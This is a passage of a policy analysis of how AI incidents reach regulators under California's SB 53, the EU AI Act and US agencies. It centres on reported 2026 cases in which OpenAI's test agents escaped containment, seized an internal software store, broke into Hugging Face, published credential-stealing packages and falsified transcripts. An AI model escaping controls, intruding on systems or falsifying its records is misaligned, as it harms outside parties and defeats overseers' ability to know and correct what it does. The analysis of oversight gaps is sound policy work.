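Arnold and Llerena object that a company must decide that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has materially increased before it has to report anything, yet officials often cannot judge either point without the information a report would provide. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators published the evidence of falsified records 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement. They add that if a law requires reports only after harm on a massive scale, those reports will mostly contain what governments already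 know.

They would require companies to report whatever is likely to change people's understanding of the risks: unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and supply the details afterwards. It could put less urgent matters in periodic reports. The agency would also need power to refine the rules and to investigate. The four items that SB 53 requires companies to report to California would not have included how hard OpenAI's test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, or when it planned to restart the tests.

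The reply is persuasive about deception, which is a poor trigger for reporting because it depends on what an agent was trying to do. It is less persuasive about "unexpected" behaviour, which could cover nearly everything a new model does. A better trigger would be an agent taking control of a computer system without permission, whether the system belongs to the developer or someone else. Logs can often show within hours whether this has happened.

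Such a rule would have applied on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over its software store. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. State officials would probably not have prevented the attack in those three days. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and, before the tests resumed on 7 July, might have asked why they did it. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, after the attack was over.

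In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the original bill, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of it (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and on 18 November his office announced further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

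The Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change what counts as a critical safety incident. The law provides for an annual review of some of its definitions, and the California Department of Technology has been collecting public comments for it. That review covers which models and companies fall under the law, but not which incidents they have to report. It could consider whether to lower the computing threshold now that less capable models are also doing dangerous things, a question Guru raised at the hearing.

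## The EU AI Office

California decided that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, but OpenAI did report it to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Unlike Cal OES, it can demand documents from a company, examine its models and fine it. The Office has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach. In early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers to its questions.

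### Which incidents companies must report, and when

Article 55 of the Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning that they are capable enough to do serious damage across the EU. According to Kodama and Chen, the rules bind any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these companies to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

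The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that a company can sign and follow to show that it complies with the Act. Article 55 itself gives no number of days. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, but still has to obey Article 55. A company that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and it may receive more requests for information because the Office knows less about how it works.

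| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A fatality | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, whether to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a cyberattack. This may be because an attack can still be spreading when the company learns of it, and because it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

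The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The company must note in the report anything it does not yet know, and it can provide the root cause analysis later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. California does not require these updates or a final report.

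Signatories must also look for incidents by checking sources such as police and media reports, academic research and incident databases, and must tell users and business customers how to report a problem. This is one of the few legal provisions aimed at reducing recognition delay, although a company that searches media reports will find only incidents that someone else has already noticed.

### The five-day deadline applied to Hugging Face

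If the Hugging Face breach was a "serious cybersecurity breach", OpenAI had five days to report it, but the deadline depends on when the company became aware of it.

| Clock starts | What OpenAI knew | Five days end |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a test were misusing the internal software store | 2 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over the store as administrators | 10 July |
| 20 July | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | 25 July |

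OpenAI easily met the deadline if it is counted from 20 July. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so the Commission heard within about a day of OpenAI's finding the link. The official did not say whether OpenAI's first message included everything the Code requires. Reuters' sources believed that OpenAI staff had spotted clues over the weekend of 18–19 July. If those clues amounted to a reasonable suspicion, the deadline would move to 23 or 24 July, which OpenAI still met.

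The June alert cannot have set the deadline for reporting the Hugging Face breach, because that deadline would have passed on 2 July, nine days before the agents extracted any confidential data. The alert could only have started the reporting period for a different incident, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software store. The responders on 27 June may not have known about that takeover, but OpenAI knew on 5 July. If the takeover was reportable, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents extracted the data.

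On 10 July, the office did not yet have any power to stop OpenAI's tests. Like an early report to California, a report to the office that day would have helped mainly by making OpenAI examine why the agents had attacked the store.

The later deadlines are less demanding. On 29 July OpenAI found one more version of a related model still running. If we treat the incident as resolved that day, the final report was due on 27 September.

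### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI models badly because lawmakers wrote it for AI systems. In the Act, a model is a component, and a system is the setup that puts it to some use. The rules originally covered only systems with a particular purpose. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) explains that lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release but kept the old definition. Of the harms the definition lists, only "serious harm to property" could plausibly describe what happened at Hugging Face. Property here appears to mean physical objects. If so, OpenAI had no duty to report, because the agents did no physical damage.

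The Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and the Code uses similar wording. This evidently covers breaches caused by a model as well as attacks on one, such as the theft of its weights, because the guidelines' examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself elsewhere. Bastians and Herbosch find the broader view compelling because the purpose of reporting is to keep the regulator informed about large risks, and the EU's Court of Justice considers a law's purpose and context as well as its wording.

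Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A company threatened with a fine could reasonably argue that the Commission cannot add a new kind of incident to a list the legislature wrote. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, which accepted the broader wording when it signed the Code, but not for Meta, which did not sign.

Even on the Commission's reading, somebody has to decide which breaches are serious. Bastians and Herbosch point to the agents' escape from controls meant to keep them off the internet, the number of agents involved, and some agents' falsified transcripts. These are good reasons to call the breach serious in hindsight, but the falsified transcripts came to light only weeks later, and a company with five days needs a test it can apply on the first day. As in California, an agent's unauthorised control of a computer system would be a clearer trigger.

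OpenAI's other incidents suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. The Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's agents left one another about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German-language programmers' wiki that anyone can edit. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), based on a Spanish news agency's report, suggests that it arrived after the case had become public. Yet on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had not reported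 the website case. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI sent nothing until the press knew about the case.

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby. Bastians and Herbosch describe how OpenAI's agents flooded it in May with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers revealed this on 11 September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI said publicly that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

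If RubyGems was a serious breach, the five-day reporting deadline passed on 16 September at the latest, because by 11 September OpenAI had good reason to suspect that its models were involved. If OpenAI's description is right, there was nothing to report. The Office cannot easily tell which is true without the kind of information a report would contain. In a third case, OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

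### Do tests and internal models fall outside the Act?

A company may also argue that the Act did not apply to the model. The Act generally covers models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that drove the Hugging Face attack. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers believe the research exemption covers such testing.

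The exemption is defensible because companies should look for dangerous abilities before they sell a model, and they may look less hard if anything that goes wrong in a test can lead to a fine. But the Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models, so lawmakers can hardly have meant to put testing outside the regulator's remit. The exemption also makes most sense for experiments whose effects stay in the laboratory, and this one affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

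The argument for exemption is weaker in OpenAI's case than in general, because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The exemption covers research before a model reaches the market, but OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, two days before the agents extracted data from Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement is enough to trigger the reporting duty, since both the Act and the Code include incidents to which a model contributes indirectly. A useful report about Sol would then also have to describe the internal model that did most of the work. They acknowledge that the timing is a technical question, because the wider incident had already begun when Sol came out. Some lawyers go further, arguing that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even if the Commission can only enforce the rules after its launch.

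If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for saying nothing. This is a serious gap because a company's most capable model is often unreleased.

The exemption also matters for the Commission's investigation, which covers more than late or missing reports. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company that reports an incident on time can still break the law if it tested the model carelessly.

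### Routes for a capability warning

Article 55's reporting duty covers only incidents, so a finding that a model could do something dangerous has to reach the Office another way. The Code's main route is the Safety and Security Model Report, in which the company describes what the model can do, how it tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include five randomly selected examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a company to show only the reassuring ones. It must also outline the company's development plans for the next six months.

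The company owes this report by the time it puts the model on the market, so the Office may receive it on the day of release. If the company sends an interim version and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive 15 days later. The company's staff may have been using the model for weeks before the report arrives. According to the European Commission, companies must notify it earlier, when they know that they are developing such a model, but the Office then learns only that a model is coming, not what it can do.

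Companies must update the report when something undermines their reasons for calling the risk acceptable, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The listed reasons for an update include near misses, so a model's failed escape attempt could be reported to the Office even if it does not qualify as a serious incident, but only if that model or a similar one already has a report. Companies must send the reports unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, which may remove the most worrying results of classified American tests.

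The second route, which does not depend on the company, is a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about systemic risks. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can respond by conducting its own evaluation of the model. It can appoint experts from the panel to help and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access faces a fine.

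Press reports on the Commission's response to the 2026 incidents mention no qualified alert, and it is unclear whether the panel has ever sent one. The panel could have based an alert on the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published, but by then the Office could learn of the problem from those accounts itself. An alert would be more useful if a panel member learned of a danger that a company had not disclosed. That seems unlikely to happen often with unreleased models, since few outsiders get to test them.

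### How the Commission handled the 2026 cases

When the Commission first heard from OpenAI and Anthropic in July, it could ask questions but not compel answers. On 31 July an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". It gained the power to do so on 2 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the new powers, which include requesting information, obtaining access to models, requiring a company to reduce a risk, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The detailed rules for evaluating models and conducting cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

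The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They became public two days later. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. However, most of the companies may have had to answer questions only about copyright. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions had gone to some developers of the most advanced models. These questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

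Virkkunen did not name the recipients. On 1 September she wrote that the Commission was ready to do everything needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). By 9 October the German agency dpa-AFX had reported, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

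These may have been the August requests or a second, more specific set. Stanciuc dates them to October and writes that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. If Stanciuc is right, more than two months passed before the Office used its formal powers to ask about the incidents themselves.

| Date (2026) | Stage reached | Days since OpenAI's disclosure (21 July) | Days since Anthropic's disclosure (30 July) |
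|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests to developers | 34 | 25 |
| 9 October | Press names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients | 80 | 71 |
| 6 December | No formal proceedings reported | 138 | 129 |

The true intervals are slightly longer, because both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The Office's action delay also depends on what we count as an action. A formal request obliges a company to answer, but does not itself change the company's models or tests. If we count only such changes, the Office had still not acted after 138 days.

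Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would not change the models either, but it would start a process that could end in an order or a fine.

### What the powers are worth

On paper, the AI Office is the strongest public recipient of a warning about a frontier model. An AI safety institute has to negotiate for access to a model, and Cal OES has to rely on the report a company sends, but the AI Office can require companies to provide more. It can also make a company reduce a risk or recall a model, which matters more than a fine if the danger is continuing. The prospect of those powers may already have influenced both companies in July, when they informed the Commission before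 the public even though it could not yet punish them for keeping quiet.

The slow response is partly excusable. The Office had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by then Hugging Face had expelled the agents, so there was no attack left to stop. California's Attorney General took up to 118 days to sue OpenAI. In a case that may lead to a large fine, the company must also be given a chance to see the evidence and reply.

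The delay matters because OpenAI kept training and releasing models through the autumn. On 20 September, 27 days after the Office's first requests, OpenAI itself paused that work because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. One of OpenAI's models had evidently broken out while the Office was still collecting answers.

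The Office may not have enough people to move much faster. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. They have to read the model reports of every major developer and investigate incidents. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models, and can bring in experts from the panel.

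The legal doubts give companies a reason to report less. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and may now face formal proceedings over it, whereas no proceedings are known to be planned over the RubyGems incident, which it did not report. Hugging Face had already made its breach public, so reporting it made little difference to OpenAI. But a company whose agents had broken into a firm that never noticed would have a real choice about whether to disclose the breach. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop the Commission from using it to start an investigation.

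Bastians and Herbosch suggest protecting companies from sanctions if they report incidents, as aviation does, or at least promising them more lenient treatment. Full protection seems too generous for a company whose carelessness has let its agents attack somebody else. A more limited promise could work, with the Commission punishing a hidden incident more severely than the same incident reported promptly. Bastians and Herbosch also want companies to report near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, and incidents involving purely internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU. Reporting near misses would require companies to make the same difficult judgment about increased risk that has caused trouble in California. The proposal on internal models is easier to apply and would close the larger gap, but Bastians and Herbosch are unsure whether the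 Act as written allows it.

The Commission could settle some of this quickly by amending its guidelines to say that a break-in by a company's own agents is a serious incident, whether or not it began as a test. A company could still challenge that reading in court, and until a judge rules, the Office would rely partly on developers' willingness to accept it.

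## Security agencies, police and contact between governments

Some warnings are too urgent for a regulator such as the AI Office, which can take months to act. If AI agents are out of control in a hospital's network, or a customer seems to be using a model to make a nerve agent, the warning should go to the police and security agencies, which deal with attacks and crimes every day. The US government also showed in June 2026 that it could use an export law to force a company to withdraw two AI models within a day.

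### What the agencies can do

The FBI can question people and, with a court's approval, seize machines and obtain a company's records. It is the obvious agency to alert when someone is using a model to commit a crime. American law generally stops online services from volunteering the contents of users' messages to the government, but makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A company that sees a customer asking for help with a nerve agent can therefore usually tell the FBI the same day.

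An agent that misbehaves on its own is a harder case for the police. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). That may help against criminals who use AI, but hardly against a company that lost control of a test. The FBI can still investigate who is behind an intrusion, which is what Hugging Face most needed to know in July, but it has no general power to make a developer stop training a model.

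CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security, can give binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, such as to fix a flaw by a set date. It mostly offers private companies alerts and advice. It is a good agency to warn if a model can exploit widely used software, because it can reach thousands of potential victims at once, but it can't order the developer to do anything about the model.

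The White House's national cyber director coordinates the agencies' work on such threats, and the president can tell a department to use its legal powers. For Anthropic's Mythos models, those were the Commerce Department's powers over exports.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, does much of what CISA does. It issues warnings and helps victims, but doesn't punish anyone. The National Crime Agency and the police investigate hacking under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which, like the American law, depends on what a person knew and intended. None of these bodies can simply order a developer to hold back a model. The government's main experts on frontier models work at UK AISI, in a different part of government, so the police would probably need its help to judge a warning about what a model can do.

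### No federal duty to report

No federal law or order appears to require an AI company to report that its model is dangerous. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the company under attack, not on the developer whose AI agent attacked it.

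The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on cooperation. It expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Besides the voluntary testing framework, it directed agencies to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and repair software flaws. If the clearinghouse works, it would be a natural place to send a warning that a model has become good at hacking, but much less useful for a warning about a pathogen.

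On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, one of several bills before Congress. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

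The bill would let the department step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face breach fits that description far better than it fits any category in California's SB 53. But a shutdown power works only after a warning that identifies the model, so it would have achieved little in July. Until 20 July nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the department would not have known which company to send the order to.

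In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill in mid-September, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of the three had a timetable for a vote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) would start with mandatory incident reporting. Arnold asked for it at an event LawAI held with a Washington think tank after the summer's breaches, calling companies' voluntary reports "insufficient".

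### How federal agencies reacted to the summer's incidents

Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement by 16 July. The first known reaction from the White House came on 23 July, when *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident.

We can't say how long the action delay lasted, because monitoring does not end it and no federal agency has publicly described a step that did. The FBI may have worked on the case privately, as it usually does, but the most visible government action against OpenAI in the United States has been California's lawsuit.

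The FBI might have helped most between 16 and 20 July. If Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's software store and included it in its report to the police, an investigator with the right contacts at the AI companies could have linked the incident to OpenAI several days sooner. OpenAI could then have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents in later runs attacked its own research systems. But the investigator would have had to suspect that an AI company's test was responsible, which would have been an odd theory at the time.

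On 10 August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* that former officials and security experts had warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could expose the federal government to similar breaches.

OpenAI made its disclosure about government websites on 25 September. It is unclear when OpenAI told the SEC and the Census Bureau, or whether either agency responded. Federal agencies must report a possible compromise of their systems to CISA within an hour of identifying it, but an agent reading public pages does not compromise a system. The agencies therefore may have had no reason to report the activity themselves.

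### The Mythos warning

The US government's handling of Anthropic's Mythos models is the best documented case of a warning about AI capabilities reaching national officials. In the spring, Anthropic told the government that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. In June, another company told officials that someone had found a way around the safeguards on a later model, and the restrictions followed that second warning.

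| Date (2026) | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, after briefing senior officials | 0 |
| 17 April | The White House chief of staff plans to meet Anthropic's chief executive | 10 |
| 21 April | CISA still has no access to the model | 14 |
| 7–8 May | Anthropic briefs federal agencies' chief information officers | 30–31 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | 56 |
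| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 66 |
| 26 June | Selected organisations regain access to Mythos 5 | 80 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the restrictions | 84 |

Anthropic may have first warned officials in March. The news site NCT relays an Axios report of 29 March that the company was privately telling senior officials that its Mythos model made large cyberattacks "much more likely" that year. By mid-April it had briefed CISA and NIST, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the government's response, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). The same report calls the subject a "hot potato" for officials because the administration was already in a political fight with Anthropic. Even so, Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*,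 reported on 17 April that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to sound out Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about the model.

An agency can be briefed about a model without being able to use it. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could strengthen their own systems, but Axios reported on 21 April that CISA was not among them. The country's main civilian cyber agency therefore knew about the danger but could not use the model to check government software for flaws. Anthropic later briefed agencies' technology chiefs in early May and the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

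CISA got access to Mythos in June, but without clear guidance on how to use it. Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders had privately complained of poor briefings from the national cyber director's office. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) cites three people who told Reuters that by 6 July CISA was using Mythos to search government code for bugs. If this was CISA's first practical use of the warning, the delay between warning and action for federal software was about three months. Private companies moved faster because Anthropic had given them the tool along with the warning.

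The administration also argued over whether to regulate. In early May it was considering stricter oversight, and *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) advised it to watch and learn for a while first. Later that month the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then abruptly postponed it. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the postponed draft.

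### Why access was later restricted

Ten days after the order, the government did use compulsion. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

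The directive came after a US company approached senior officials, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company was concerned that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic disputes how serious this was. It reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known flaws, and concluded that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also points out that the US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

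Outsiders can't tell who was right. The directive gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and the government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the case. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger. The testing before launch doesn't settle the question, because a new technique can appear at any time.

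The legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department cited its power to put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule to every foreign person in the world. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

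The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days and before a court could decide much. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, referred to an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, so the restrictions may have made the models somewhat safer.

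OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before release, and DW reported that officials then asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, calling this a short-term step, and released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. The other company faced a legal order, rather than a request, over what looks like much the same danger.

### How governments can warn each other

A model's developer, its users and its victims are often in different countries, but there is no established international system for raising the alarm about AI. Among technical bodies, the closest to one is the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. Its members have since run joint tests to make their results easier to compare. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and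 Science, which is a fair description of its work. An institute that learned of an urgent danger would know whom to call in the other member countries. However, the network has no published procedure for emergencies, and China is not a member.

Police have an older arrangement under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Each member country keeps a contact point open around the clock, mainly so that investigators can ask each other to preserve evidence and trace suspects. The United States and Britain are members, but China is not. This channel would suit an inquiry into an attack by an unknown agent, but not a warning about a model that has yet to attack anyone.

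Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, provided they have an agreement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, since the AI Office may soon hold information that American officials need. They say such an exchange still needs investment, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used the article to pass on an AI incident report.

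Article 78(5) permits, but does not require, sharing with "regulatory authorities". Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator, so the two foreign bodies best able to understand a report may not be entitled to receive it directly. A company can avoid this problem by sending its report to several governments itself.

The channel between the United States and China is newer and less clear. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. The governments have not explained publicly who would answer a message, what either side would have to report, or how quickly. Neither government is known to have used the channel. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

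The channel could still be valuable if an American company's agents attacked Chinese systems, because China might otherwise mistake a failed test for a deliberate attack. But the US government would first have to know about the attack, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' work until a week after they had been expelled. If China asked about an intrusion during such a week, American officials might sincerely but wrongly deny responsibility.

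### When another country should be told

Governments also need to decide which incidents to contact each other about. Gomez and colleagues have published a test in which officials apply eight criteria in order.

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | If so, discard |
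| 3. Immediate danger | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Escalate at once, even without harm |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Counts towards escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it need other countries' help? | Escalate if the harm is also severe |
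| 7. Permanence | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? | Counts as a separate ground for concern |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? | Alert |

Escalating an incident means asking for international coordination, while an alert only shares information or offers support. Incidents that meet none of the conditions need no international response. The fourth criterion exists because some harms look minor one at a time. At its peak, the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. The combined harm was severe, even though each image alone might count as a moderate harm.

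Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents. Under the test, five warranted escalation, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, and two warranted an alert. The other three needed no international response, among them an alleged plot to use ricin and a case in which a credible warning was not passed on. The trial shows that people can apply the test to real events, but the same researchers had designed the test, and governments under pressure may disagree more about the answers.

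The Hugging Face breach would have passed the third criterion on most readings, since OpenAI lost control of agents that then attacked another company. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software store on 5 July might also have passed, in which case other governments would have heard nearly a week before Hugging Face lost any data. Nobody could count on that without a clearer definition of "loss of control". One of the ten trial incidents involved an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy, and it led only to an alert even though it belonged to the loss-of-control category. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, acknowledge that definitions are weakest for manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control.

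UK AISI's incident in July would probably have led to an alert under the eighth criterion, because other testers were giving similar models similar freedom.

Such triggers are easier to apply when they are measurable, as in an EU law on the financial sector's digital resilience. Its thresholds include whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two member states. A bank can measure these during an incident, but officials dealing with an AI incident may find it harder to agree on whether a developer has lost control.

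### Speed and secrecy

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used security powers to stop hundreds of millions of people from using two models, and it did so within a day. The AI Office, by contrast, spent months asking questions. If the danger had been as grave as officials feared, acting that quickly could have prevented a great deal of harm. Security agencies can also keep information secret.

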